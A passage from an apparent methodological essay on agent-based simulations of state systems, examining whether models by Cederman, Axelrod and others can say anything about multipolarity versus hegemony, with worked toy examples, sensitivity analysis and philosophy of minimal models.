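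He was bolder about the implications. If the idea were right, theories that treat the balance of power as a resting point, such as the realist Kenneth Waltz's, would be a poor place to start, because wars would come from a system that never settles. This would matter for multipolarity, but the argument depends on the mechanism and not just the line. If large wars are those that few leaders were willing to stop, or those with many bloody battles, the line is no evidence against a stable balance.

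### War sizes and the number of powers

Even if someone established Cederman's mechanism, a forecaster would know little about polarity, because the same law of war sizes can hold in systems that end with very different numbers of states. The 2001 sample run ended with six states and the 2003 run with 35, and both produced a roughly straight line.

In an endnote, *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* mentions a preliminary analysis of ancient China between 659 and 221 BC, which Cederman carried out with the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui. The casualty figures are very incomplete, but the results were promising for a power law, with an even steeper slope than in Europe. The Chinese system ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals, which no state ever did in Europe. If the Chinese result holds up, a good fit to Richardson's law is compatible with both multipolarity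 and hegemony.

The modern record suggests the same thing, though less strongly. Between 1823 and 2003 the world went from several great powers to two, and then to the predominance of the United States. Clauset found that the sizes and timing of wars over this period were consistent with an unchanging process, and called this stability a mystery, given how much else had changed. But large wars are rare, so the test could easily miss a real change. The relative quiet since 1945 would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

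The war-size models also leave out much of what might decide the number of powers. Defensive alliances made a hegemon more likely in Cederman's 1997 book, but neither version of the war-size model includes alliances. When he tried adding strictly defensive ones, the system became calmer and the large wars disappeared, so the model no longer matched the historical pattern. The 66 states at step 500 reflect his choice of settings rather than a finding. He needed many states to have enough wars to count, so he adjusted the settings of the first phase until many survived.

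### What history shows about polarity itself

A forecaster interested in polarity would do better to compare the number of powers in a model with the number in history. According to the historian Charles Tilly, whom Cederman cites, early modern Europe had about 500 political units that were more or less independent, and by the twentieth century it had about 20. The number of states also falls in the simulations, from 900 to 66 and then six, or from about 200 to 35.

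The fall from 500 units to 20 involved a great deal of conquest and merger, but it was not a trend towards hegemony. Several great powers existed at the end, as they had at the beginning, and most of the units that disappeared had never been strong enough to count as poles. The fall also did not continue after 1900. The number of units had halved roughly once a century, so someone extending the trend would have expected about ten European states by 2000. There were more than forty, mainly because empires and federations had broken up. Neither version of the war-size model includes secession, so neither could have produced this reversal.

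Europe is also a risky target for a model of polarity. Much of the theory of the balance of power grew out of European diplomacy, so Europe's history cannot independently test it. A modeller who knows that several powers survived in Europe may also keep adjusting a model until several survive there too. Citing that result as evidence that rival powers, or rival AI systems, tend to stay in balance would then be circular.

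In other parts of the world, one power sometimes absorbed the others, as Rome did in the Mediterranean and Qin did in China. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of pre-modern and non-European systems, covering both failures to balance and successes. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) found no general tendency towards balance in such systems. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post summarising a review essay on four books, similarly concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, though there is a case for a weak one.

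This is better evidence about polarity than any fit to war sizes, and it counts against the assumption that competing powers will reliably check a would-be hegemon. It can't be used to estimate how often hegemony occurs, partly because there are too few cases. If four out of eight systems had ended in hegemony, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 16 to 84 per cent, even if all eight were independent.

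The cases are not fully independent either. Rome's Mediterranean contained the remains of the Greek state system, and today's global system grew out of the European one. The frequency also depends on whether one counts years or outcomes. An observer in 300 BC would have classified China as a system of several powers, as it had been for centuries, but one eighty years later would have called it a hegemony. China in this period looks overwhelmingly multipolar if one counts years, but is a clear case of conquest by one state if one counts outcomes. A forecaster needs to count years to predict the state of a system at a particular date, and outcomes to predict how the competition eventually ends.

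### Matching several patterns at once

Modellers can address equifinality by requiring one model to match several patterns, including some that nobody used to build it. Volker Grimm and colleagues described this approach in *Science* in 2005 under the name pattern-oriented modelling, drawing mainly on ecology. One of their examples was a model of European beech forest designed around the forest's patchwork of growth stages and its layers of different heights. The model also gave realistic results for the ages of the canopy trees and the location of very old trees, which had played no part in its design.

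If a wrong model has a one in three chance of matching any single pattern, it has only about a one in eighty chance of matching four independent patterns. But the patterns are often not independent. *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (2020) presents a model in which violence branches at random from place to place. It reproduces the heavy tails of several properties of conflicts, the way these properties grow as a conflict lasts, and the mathematical relations between the tails and the growth. Matching all of these is a harder test than matching a single slope, but the quantities build up together over the life of a conflict, so a model that gets one of them right is more likely to get the others right too.

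For polarity, which patterns a simulation reproduces matters as much as how many. The sizes of states are more relevant than the sizes of wars, because state sizes distinguish a system with one very large state and many small ones from a system of equals. Cederman's 2008 slides compare the sizes of states in a later version of the model with those of real states. Both follow a log-normal curve, which means that the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. The simulated bell is much narrower, with a spread of about 0.1, compared with 1.02 for the real states of 1815 and 0.79 for those of 1998. The simulated states were therefore far more alike in size than real ones. The model reproduced the form of the curve but not the degree of inequality, which is the part that bears on hegemony.

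Reproducing where and when empires actually arose is a harder test. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* describes a simulation of farming states and nomadic confederations on a realistic map of Eurasia. Researchers can check whether its empires appear in the right places at the right times, and a rival mechanism is less likely to match these by accident than to produce a straight line. But the model's inputs already include a good deal of history, including where and when the first states arise, when farming improves in each region and when horse cavalry appears. The model therefore deserves credit for what it gets right beyond those inputs, and little for an empire that later grows where the modeller placed the first states.

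We can learn more from a simulation that fails to reproduce a historical pattern than from one that succeeds. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a survey of mathematical research on history, describes a model by Kondor and Turchin that tested whether soil exhaustion could explain the booms and busts of early farming populations. Soil exhaustion could not explain them, and the survey gives this as its clearest case of a model used to refute a hypothesis. Modellers of state systems could similarly try to show, for example, that a proposed cause of balance cannot preserve several powers under any plausible settings.

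Europe and ancient China would make a good pair of cases for testing whether a model reproduces polarity, the number of major powers in a system. A modeller could settle the rules using Europe alone, then change only the map and starting positions to those of China in the seventh century BC, and see whether one state usually conquers the rest. A model in which several powers survived in Europe and a single empire formed in China would have passed a test it could easily have failed. Two cases are still very few. The modeller would also know both outcomes in advance, so it would be best to publish the rules before running the second case. None of the models discussed so far has passed such a test.

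## How much does the outcome depend on choices the modeller made?

Even a modeller who runs the same rules on Europe and ancient China has to choose the rules and the numbers in them. A model simple enough to solve by hand shows that these choices can almost entirely determine how many states survive.

### A model with two parameters

This example, invented for illustration, tracks only the number of states, n, and leaves out maps, armies and wealth. Each pair of states merges at rate c, and each state splits in two at rate s. If time is measured in years, c = 0.01 means that a given pair has about a 1 per cent chance of merging in a given year. Hegemony means n = 1.

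With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so mergers happen at a total rate of c × n(n − 1)/2 and splits at a total rate of s × n. In the long run, the number of states goes up from n to n + 1 as often as it comes down from n + 1 to n, because it cannot make the same step up twice without coming down in between. If p(n) is the share of time with n states, then

p(n) × s × n = p(n + 1) × c × (n + 1) × n/2.

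Cancelling n and rearranging gives

p(n + 1) = p(n) × L/(n + 1), where L = 2s/c.

Repeating this step from n = 1 upwards shows that p(n) is proportional to L^n/n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The shares have to add up to 1, and the terms L^n/n! from n = 1 upwards add up to e^L − 1. The share of time under hegemony is therefore

p(1) = L/(e^L − 1).

The table shows the results for c = 0.01 and three splitting rates.

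| Splitting rate s | L | One state | Two states | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 90% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

A modeller who made no programming mistakes would report that states nearly always end up under one ruler if they chose the first rate, and almost never if they chose the last.

If states cannot split (s = 0), hegemony is certain, and c affects only how long it takes. Starting from 100 states with c = 0.01, it takes 198 years on average, and for about half of that time only two states are left. Someone observing the system during the second hundred years might well mistake this for a stable balance.

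In this example, a large state is no more likely than a small one to absorb others, so the example leaves out the feedback that drives the conquest models. It is not suitable for estimating anything about real states.

So far any two states could merge. Now suppose that the states sit around a ring and only neighbours can merge. A ring of n states has n borders, so mergers happen at a total rate of c × n, while splits still happen at s × n. With c = 0.01 and s = 0.05, there are five splits for every merger, however many states there are, so the number of states grows without limit, doubling about every 17 years. The same rates gave an average of ten states when any pair could merge, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of n and mergers eventually catch up with splits.

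At the lowest splitting rate, the ring makes little difference. A single state remains 90 or 95 per cent of the time, depending on a detail that few people would think to specify. The last two states on a ring share two borders, so the modeller has to decide whether they merge at the normal rate or at twice that rate.

A modeller can find the endless fragmentation only by changing the structure of the model. In the original version, the number of states settles around some average for all positive rates c and s, so varying them would never have revealed it.

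### Tuning the war-size model

Published models have many more parameters. For the 2001 model of war sizes, Cederman lists ten, not counting the grid size or the settings for military innovation. They include the share of states that start with resources, the share of its forces that a state can move between borders, and the chance that a battle ends in stalemate. He wrote that calibration "turned out to be rather difficult". The system had to produce some big wars without falling into permanent warfare, which would have left too few separate wars to count.

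Cederman chose two of the settings to keep many states alive. The first is the distance over which a capital can collect income. A capital receives about 99 per cent of the income of a province two squares away, 60 per cent at three squares and 24 per cent at four. The second is the share it receives from distant land, which is 20 per cent. A state that conquers far from home therefore gains little strength. Cederman explained that he set the distance low because he wanted "reasonably stable, multipolar systems" for the first phase. When the share from distant land was much higher than 20 per cent, conquest became so easy that huge wars engulfed the system at once.

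The other setting is the advantage a state needs before it attacks. He settled on 2.2 to 1 because it left about the right number of states. Much higher thresholds left fewer states, even though they made states more cautious about attacking. He attributed this to weaker competition, which fits the finding in his 1997 book that strong defences can help a hegemon. Ratios of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 also produced power laws, though the higher ratios generally needed larger innovations to set off big wars.

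Cederman acknowledged that the range of settings that produced a realistic power law was "probably too narrow". He said that unless a model could produce the law over a wide range of them, its agreement with the historical record would be a mere coincidence.

Some of this tuning is harmless in a study of war sizes, but anyone forecasting polarity should treat the 66 states left after the first phase as a product of the distance setting and the attack threshold.

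### The order in which states act

A simulation needs a rule for the order in which states move. Imagine three states in a row, A, B and C, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2. Each can attack only its neighbours, and does so if it is at least twice as strong. The attacker always wins and adds the loser's strength to its own. If A moves first, it absorbs B, rises to 15 and then absorbs C, which leaves one state. If B moves first, it absorbs C and rises to 7. A is then less than twice as strong as B, so two states survive.

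If the program picks the order in which states move at random, half the runs end in hegemony. If the strongest state always moves first, all the runs end in hegemony, and if the weakest always moves first, none do. The strengths and the attack rule are the same in every case.

If all the states move at once, the modeller still has to decide what happens when A attacks B while B is attacking C. B might have to divide its forces, or it might take C and lose its homeland in the same turn.

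In Bremer and Mihalka's hexagon model, states acted one after another and fought in pairs. *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* argues that this design is unsuited to studying how far wars spread, because the program sets the order of the fights. In Cederman's models, all states instead go through each stage together. They first divide their forces among their borders, then decide whether to attack, and borders change only after the fighting. When two claims to territory conflict, the program processes them in random order.

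Simultaneous moves also affect the results. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, the study of overconfident states, each state attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, so several states often attack the same weak victim in the same step and the victim has to split its defences. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman give this as one of three reasons why overconfident states do well. The advantage would presumably shrink if the attackers came one at a time, because the victim could meet each with its full strength, but Johnson and his colleagues do not appear to have tested this.

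### The shape of the map

The edge of a map protects the states along it. Suppose a one-square state has 60 units of strength and spreads them evenly over its borders, and its neighbours attack only with an advantage of 2.2 to 1. In the middle of a square grid, the state has four borders with 15 units on each, so a neighbour needs 33 units to attack. At the edge it has three borders and a neighbour needs 44, and in a corner it has two and a neighbour needs 66. On a hexagonal grid, a state in the middle has six borders and a neighbour needs only 22.

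The sample run in *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* ended with 35 states, and some of the small ones survived partly because the edge of the grid shielded them. Only 196 of the 2,500 squares lie on the edge, but a state needs just one of them to have a side that nobody can attack from. Some of the multipolarity in that run therefore comes from the grid's edge. Real states can also have protected sides, such as a coast or a mountain range, but a modeller who wants to represent these should put them where they occur in reality.

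Pepinsky suggested rerunning existing simulations on differently shaped maps, perhaps a sphere, and comparing the results. *Fortune Favours the Bold* did something close to this by using boards with and without edges. But it doesn't separately report how many states survived on each kind of board, so readers can't tell whether the two differed in polarity.

Modellers outside political science face these problems too. In *Methodological Issues of Spatial Agent-Based Models*, Manson, An and colleagues (2020) drew on eight overviews of such models, published between 1997 and 2017, from fields that include geography and ecology. The difficulties they list include how to represent space, whether agents should act one after another or all at once, and how to calibrate and validate a model. They found it "somewhat humbling" that most of these difficulties were as pressing as they had been twenty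 years earlier.

### Whether states can split or ally

The war-size models and *Fortune Favours the Bold* make hegemony permanent by assumption, as the two-parameter example did when its splitting rate was zero. The war-size models have no secession, so a province becomes independent only through an enemy's conquests. This can increase the number of states, which rose from 200 to 205 during the first 500 steps of the later version's sample run. But a state that has conquered the whole map has no enemies left, so it can never lose a province. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, the program stops once one state remains.

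This assumption does not make hegemony inevitable by the end of a run, since Cederman's sample runs stopped with six and 35 states. But it biases the comparison towards hegemony, because several powers can become one by chance and that one can never break up.

The choice to leave out secession also explains much of the tuning. If states could break up, new ones would replace some of those lost to conquest. Without secession, many states can survive only if conquest is slowed down, and Cederman mentions the lack of secession when he explains why the first phase needed such precise settings.

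In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, where provinces can secede, large states collapse as well as grow. The contrast with Cederman's model suggests that secession may matter, but the two models differ in many other ways, including the hierarchies of villages and chiefs in *Cycling*. A better test would run the same model with and without secession. Cederman had built secession into an extension of his model but left it out of these runs because he was studying how states consolidate.

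The treatment of alliances is similarly lopsided. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, joint attacks arise without being programmed, because several states pick the same weak victim. Joint defence would need extra rules for when states help one another and how they treat those that don't. A modeller who leaves alliances out to keep the program simple therefore gets cooperation among attackers but none among defenders. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman expected that adding defensive alliances would protect weak states. The 1997 book suggests the opposite, so it is hard to say in advance whether leaving them out favours hegemony.

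In the 2001 model, innovation makes the states that adopt it readier to attack for the rest of the run. Cederman noted that in reality defenders respond with innovations of their own, so the balance between attack and defence tends to recover. He thought adding such responses might make the model less dependent on its exact settings.

### Sensitivity analysis

Modellers can find out how much such choices matter through sensitivity analysis, in which they systematically change parameters and assumptions and record how much the result changes. The simplest way is to change one at a time.

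*From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* tests many of the modeller's choices. Its model has seventeen parameters besides the dimensions of the grid. Cederman ran the standard version fifteen times and each of ten variations fifteen times. Except for removing new technology or alerts, the changes made fairly little difference. The median slope was −0.55 in the standard runs, and it stayed between −0.52 and −0.59 when he raised the share of forces that states can move between borders from 50 to 90 per cent, doubled the income from distant provinces, or enlarged the grid to 75 by 75. Changing the rule for counting wars mattered about as much. When a lull had to last 40 steps instead of 20 before new fighting counted as a separate war, the median slope was −0.50, and with 10 steps it was −0.60.

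He concluded that the power law survived over a "reasonably large range", a more favourable judgement than in 2001. Extreme values of almost any parameter could still make it disappear. He kept some settings fixed throughout, including the damage done in battle and the rate at which states adopt new technology.

The results of these 165 runs cover only slopes, measures of fit, and the range and number of wars, not the number of surviving states. They therefore show that the sizes of wars are fairly stable, but not whether polarity is. Changing a setting could double the number of surviving states without affecting the sizes of wars.

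Changing one parameter at a time can also miss the effect of changing two together. In the two-parameter example, hegemony holds 90 per cent of the time when c = 0.01 and s = 0.001. Raising s to 0.01 reduces this to 31 per cent, and so does lowering c to 0.001. A modeller who tried each change separately might conclude that hegemony always holds at least about a third of the time. Making both changes raises L to 20, and hegemony then holds about 0.000004 per cent of the time.

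Cederman ran into this kind of interaction. When he lowered the attack threshold from 3 to 2.5, he also had to halve the amount of technological change to keep the runs from degenerating into one enormous war. The power law therefore holds at the lower threshold only with this second adjustment.

The thorough alternative is to try every combination, but the number of runs rises very fast with the number of parameters. *Fortune Favours the Bold* did this for only five settings, and its 162 combinations took 8,100 runs. For the seventeen parameters of Cederman's later model, three values each would give about 129 million combinations. With fifteen runs of each and one second per run, a single processor would need about 61 years. A thousand processors would need roughly three weeks, so computing time is a weaker excuse than it was in 2003. These figures cover only the numerical parameters, however.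 Testing either order of moves, maps with and without edges, and the presence or absence of secession and of alliances would multiply the number of runs by sixteen, and each new rule would add its own parameters.

Modellers often compromise by drawing perhaps a few thousand random combinations of parameter values from the full range and estimating how much of the variation in the outcome each parameter accounts for. This method detects many interactions between parameters with modest computation, but it can miss an unusual outcome that occurs only in a small part of the range.

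No method helps with a parameter that the modeller leaves out. The 162 combinations in *Fortune Favours the Bold* all had war costs of zero and the same attack threshold, a 50 per cent chance of winning. Both mattered a great deal when varied separately. As war costs rose, the advantage of overconfidence shrank. If states were willing to attack with less than an even chance of winning, the advantage passed to states that underrated themselves, and the world became peaceful. The study reports both results, but a reader who saw only the 162 combinations would think the main result much more secure than it is.

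### When is a result robust?

A result is robust within a model if it holds across all the settings that someone has reason to take seriously. Robustness is therefore a property of a particular claim. In the two-parameter example, "one state is left more than half the time" is true whenever s is less than about 0.63 times c, and false otherwise. Without splitting, one state is always left at any merger rate above zero, so this result would look perfectly robust if only c were varied. But if states can split, even very rarely, one state is left only most of the time. A further test is whether separately built models agree.

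One defence of these models is that their sensitivity is itself useful. Varying a parameter whose value nobody knows shows whether the value matters, and researchers can then concentrate on measuring the parameters that do. The two-parameter example depends only on the ratio of s to c, so someone could apply it without knowing either rate. Pepinsky accepts much of this defence. He considers the approach of a study by Saam and Harrer, which tried out different ideas of what social norms do, more tenable than treating the chosen values as self-evident. He suggests that a modeller of war could vary the share of a territory's resources that fighting destroys, from none to all, to learn how the material rewards of conquest affect the number of wars. Cederman's 1997 book similarly argued that simulations offer "heuristic insights" by showing under what conditions a claim about world politics would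 hold.

Pepinsky replies that researchers have no clear criteria for how much sensitivity is acceptable, so modellers can disagree about whether a result that survives small changes but fails under large ones is robust or fragile. He also shares the worry about modellers who keep adjusting a model until its output resembles the real world, and notes that they can change its basic assumptions as well as its parameters.

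He is right that there is no general standard, and there probably cannot be one, because the same uncertainty can barely affect the result in one part of a model's range and make it useless in another. Suppose someone using the two-parameter example knows the ratio of s to c only to within a factor of three. If the ratio lies between 0.05 and 0.15, hegemony holds between 95 and 86 per cent of the time, which is precise enough for most purposes. If it lies between 0.5 and 1.5, hegemony holds anywhere from 58 to 16 per cent of the time.

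But a forecaster can do without a general standard by checking whether the outcome changes within the range of parameter values that are plausible given the evidence. Someone has to establish that range first. Cederman thought that data on how much income states can extract, and on the balance between attack and defence, might eventually make this possible for his model. Until someone has such data, modellers can use a sensitivity analysis to identify which parameters determine how many powers survive, but not to tell which outcome to expect.

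## What can a simulation establish if it cannot predict?

A modeller who knows which parameters matter, but not their real-world values, cannot forecast how many powers will survive. Many modellers reply that forecasting is only one reason to build a model. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) gives sixteen others, including explaining a pattern, guiding data collection, challenging an accepted theory and confining outcomes to a plausible range. Plate tectonics, he points out, explains earthquakes but cannot predict when and where the next one will occur. He also argues that anyone who imagines how a war would unfold is already running a model, with hidden assumptions that nobody can check.

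That last argument is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them true. Confining outcomes to a range is also harder than it sounds. For example, if a model does not include secession, its range of outcomes leaves out every break-up of an empire.

Explanation is the most ambitious of Epstein's alternatives. To explain a large-scale pattern, the modeller gives simple agents plausible rules and checks whether their interactions produce it. One of his examples is a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona and then abandoned it. The simulated households grow maize, multiply and move, and their numbers rise and collapse much as the real population did. Epstein considers this model explanatory but does not insist that it is predictive.

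If the pattern appears in the simulation, the rules are a candidate explanation for it. They are enough to produce the pattern, but other rules may be too (equifinality). Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it shows how something could come about. Simulating the pattern is not enough to provide a how-actually explanation, which identifies the causes that really brought it about.

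### Seven purposes and their tests

In 2019 the modeller Bruce Edmonds and several colleagues argued that nobody can judge a simulation without knowing its purpose. They distinguished seven purposes, each with its own test.

| Purpose | What the modeller has to check |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether the model anticipates data that the modeller did not yet know, in several cases |
| Explanation | Whether plausible mechanisms reproduce known data, and whether small changes spoil the match |
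| Description | Whether each part of the model rests on evidence about the particular case |
| Theoretical exploration | Whether a claim about the model's behaviour survives many settings and attempts to refute it |
| Illustration | Whether a single example makes the idea clear |
| Analogy | Whether the model suggests a useful way of thinking, with no claim to evidence |
| Social learning | Whether the people who build the model together come to understand one another's views |

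Only the first three purposes require a defined link between the model and observations. The test for prediction is the strictest. Edmonds and his colleagues do not count a match with data that the modeller set aside at the start as prediction, because a modeller with access to those data can keep adjusting the model until it fits them.

They warn above all against building a model for one purpose and citing it for another. By their standards, the tribute model is an illustration, and *Fortune Favours the Bold*, with its 162 settings, is theoretical exploration. Cederman's war-size models explore a theory and also offer a possible explanation of the power law. None of these modellers tested whether their model could predict how many powers would survive when that number was not already known. Citing their results as the odds of hegemony among AI systems therefore uses them for prediction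 without the test that prediction requires.

Axelrod's better-known work shows how easily this happens. Before building the tribute model, he ran tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and exploiting each other. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) reports that he later described arms races and crisis bargaining as instances of the game, and suggested that advice to its players might also help national leaders. Edmonds and his colleagues class the tournaments as an analogy, because Axelrod did not tie the game to precise measurements. Zhao and colleagues cite critics who counted over 16,000 articles on the prisoner's dilemma since 1960 and concluded that it had largely failed to explain what social scientists wanted to explain.

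Another critic, Eckhart Arnold, complained that modellers tend to call such work exploratory only after someone questions its relevance. Axelrod called the tribute model an existence proof from the start, so it isn't open to this criticism. But the complaint would apply to a forecaster who cites a simulation as a reason to expect hegemony and then, when challenged, says the simulation only showed that hegemony was possible.

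### Toy models without a theory behind them

Physicists also use toy models, and often trust them. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) argues that how much a toy model can tell us depends largely on whether it is based on a well-confirmed theory. The paper calls models that are based on one "embedded". One example contains only the Sun and a single planet. It ignores every moon and all the other planets, yet Newton's laws give the planet an approximately elliptical orbit, as observed. Physicists can also use the theory to add the other planets back and calculate how far they would shift the orbit.

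An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid. Each person has up to eight neighbours and moves away if fewer than about 30 per cent of them belong to the same group. Starting from a random mixture, these moves soon produce segregated districts, even though everyone would have been content in a mixed one. No confirmed theory of housing yields the 30 per cent rule or predicts what happens when income and house prices are added to the model.

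A model can borrow equations from a confirmed theory and still be autonomous rather than embedded. Reutlinger and his co-authors describe an economic model in which randomly chosen pairs of agents pool their money and divide it at random. Two agents with 30 and 70 units might end up with 20 and 80. The model reproduces the general shape of real income distributions, and its mathematics comes from the physics of gases. But physicists confirmed that theory for molecules, so the economic model is autonomous. The same goes for Cederman's comparison of wars to avalanches in a sandpile.

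Reutlinger and colleagues do not discuss state-system simulations, but these belong with the autonomous models because no well-confirmed theory of world politics specifies how large an advantage leads a state to attack. Balance-of-power theory is the obvious candidate, but Wohlforth and his colleagues found that it fails as a general law. Cederman leaves out secession, and he can only build another model to study the effect of that omission because he has no equivalent of Newton's laws with which to calculate it.

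According to Reutlinger and his co-authors, embedded toy models can give how-actually explanations under certain conditions, while some autonomous ones are best read as how-possibly explanations. Other philosophers suggest that an autonomous model can identify a real tendency, even if other causes often hide it. For example, a model might show that defensive alliances tend to protect a future hegemon from rivals. This view may be true of some models, but without a theory of how tendencies combine, nobody can tell whether the alliance tendency contributed to any actual case of hegemony.

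On their account, the scientist also has to grasp the model to gain understanding from it. Readers can understand Cederman's finding about alliances because they can follow the reasoning about counterweights that never grow. They would understand much less from a bare count of hegemonies produced by a program with seventeen parameters.

### What a single counterexample refutes

An existence proof shows that stated assumptions can produce an outcome. It can refute only a claim that they cannot produce it, or that something else must happen. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an outcome always follows from certain conditions or never occurs without them. Schelling's model is a counterexample to the claim that segregation never occurs without strong prejudice. But a claim that an outcome usually follows from certain conditions can be true despite many counterexamples, as long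 as they are the exception.

A model's artificial details do little harm when the model is used to provide a counterexample. If P guaranteed O, it would do so on a 20-by-20 grid too, so a critic cannot dismiss a counterexample just because it happens on a grid. The grid becomes a serious problem when someone generalises from the model, because O might depend on the grid. The same run can therefore be strong evidence against a universal claim but very weak evidence about what usually happens.

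A counterexample can still fail if the program contains an error or if the case does not satisfy the premises as their defenders meant them. A debate described in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) illustrates the second problem. Some linguists hold that children could not learn grammar from the limited speech they hear without innate knowledge of language. A language model that learns grammar without such knowledge built in looks like a counterexample. But current models train on thousands of times more language than a child hears, so defenders of the claim can reply that the premise of limited speech does not hold.

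### Does balancing always stop a would-be hegemon?

Cederman's 1997 model is a counterexample to the claim that balancing always works, if balancing means forming defensive alliances. Lazer objected to the model's hundreds of tiny states, in effect doubting that it satisfied the realists' premises.

A smaller, invented example avoids that objection. Three great powers have strengths of 10, 6 and 6. The stronger side wins any fight, and the winner adds the loser's strength to its own. The two weaker powers have a firm alliance, but each can send only half its forces to help the other. When the strongest power attacks one of them, it faces 6 + 3 = 9 and wins. It then has 16 against the last power's 6 and wins again.

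Defenders of the claim can add a premise that allies must send enough help. In this example, they would need to send at least two-thirds of their forces, which would raise the defence to 10 and stop the attack. The revised claim may well be true, but it is no longer about alliances in general. The counterexample shows that an alliance alone is not sufficient, but it provides no evidence about how often real allies send two-thirds of their forces, and therefore about how often balancing works.

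Qin's conquest of all its rivals is better evidence than any model against the claim that balancing always prevents one state from conquering the rest. But a defender of the claim can say that Qin's rivals never balanced properly, and historians could argue about that for a long time. In a simulation, the alliance rule is part of the program, so there is no doubt that the states followed it.

### Must rivalry without a common government end in one winner?

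Several actors prosper in some runs of Axelrod's tribute model, but its rules forbid conquest, so those runs do not show that several actors can survive when rivals can eliminate each other. Cederman's war-size models allow conquest, and their sample runs ended with several states. But a finite run can refute only the claim that one winner will emerge within a set time, such as 10,000 steps, not the claim that one will emerge eventually.

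Mathematics can settle this question, although a longer run of the simulation cannot. In the two-parameter example with a merger rate of 0.01 a year and a splitting rate of 0.05, a single remaining state lasts 20 years on average before it splits, so no victory is permanent. This refutes the claim that rivalry must end in a lasting hegemony, but not the weaker claim that one power will win at some point, because the system does return to a single state about once every 44,000 years on average. In the ring version, the weaker claim is also false, because a system that starts with ten states has about a one in two million chance of ever reaching one.

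Someone who still expects a single winner can reply that a modern hegemon would prevent its provinces from breaking away. The example provides no evidence for or against this empirical claim, because its splitting rate is invented.

Forecasters who already give both multipolarity and hegemony a real chance learn nothing from a proof that each is possible. They can learn more from the conditions in the revised claims, which are how much help allies send and how often conquered territory breaks away. Historians and political scientists can look for evidence on both conditions.

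### Can such a model teach anything about the world?

The counterexamples so far concern what follows logically from a set of premises. Philosophers disagree about whether a very simple model can also justify a change of belief about the world. Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that even what he called a minimal model can. Suzuki and Sugawara quote a definition of such a model as one that "lacks any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation to the world", where isomorphism means a match in structure.

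Grüne-Yanoff holds that people learn from a model if it justifies changing their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. With minimal models, the hypothesis must be that something is impossible or necessary, and the model must be credible. He takes this idea of credibility from the economist Robert Sugden. A credible model, like a realistic novel, must be coherent and fit common experience, but it need not be true.

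Both sides of the dispute discuss the hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. Animals often settle disputes without serious injury, and one explanation was that restraint evolved because it benefits the group. In the game, hawks fight over food until one is hurt, while doves back down from hawks and share with each other. Suppose the food is worth 4 and being injured counts as −10. Two hawks get −3 each on average, a hawk takes all 4 from a dove, and two doves get 2 each. Hawks do better than doves when they make up less than 40 per cent of the animals, and worse when they make up more. Doves therefore survive even though each animal competes only for itself, which counts against the idea that restraint requires a benefit to the group.

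Fumagalli (2015), in *No Learning from Minimal Models*, objects that defenders of this view have not explained which features of a minimal model would justify a change of belief. He argues that nobody can learn about a real target from such a model without adding information or assumptions about that target. In the hawk-dove case, a biologist needs some reason to think that real animals inherit fighting styles and that injuries lower their reproductive success. In a longer critique, *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), he also rejects a looser definition that would include models not yet shown to resemble the world, because he thinks it makes the defenders' thesis trivial.

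Grüne-Yanoff and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling replied that the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of possibility. An outcome is epistemically possible if it is compatible with what we know, and objectively possible if it really could happen, regardless of what we know. They argue that minimal models can support claims of objective possibility. Fumagalli, in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, denies that these models can do so by themselves, but accepts that highly idealised models may do so if they have some link to their target.

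Fumagalli seems right about models that resemble nothing at all, but simulated state systems resemble real ones in some respects. We know from history that states conquer their neighbours, form alliances and lose provinces. That knowledge lets us move from "several powers can survive under these rules" to "several powers could survive in a real system of this kind". Grüne-Yanoff's credibility test relies on the same sort of knowledge. We have little of it about advanced AI systems that compete for territory or resources of their own, so finding a story about them credible tells us less.

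### Where state-system simulations fall on a scale of plausibility

Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations as a matter of degree and offer a four-level scale. They designed the scale for simulations whose agents run on large language models, but also apply it to older simulations.

At Level 0, a program has no defined pattern to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. At Level 1, the modeller defines a target pattern in measurable terms and the program reproduces it by any means. At Level 2, the modeller must also offer a hypothesis about how the pattern arises and say which parts of the program stand for which real causes. Level 3 requires evidence that could count against the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues put Schelling's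 model at Level 2. The Anasazi model reaches Level 3 because its builders estimated harvests from tree rings and soil studies.

They rate none of the classic state-system simulations, but their checklist is easy to apply to these models. Poulshock's 2016 model belongs at Level 0 because it has no target pattern yet. Cederman's 1997 model fits Level 2 because its mechanism linking alliances to the number of surviving powers can be stated and criticised, but no measurements support it. The network version of the tribute model arguably reaches Level 3 because it uses real data on alliances and steel production.

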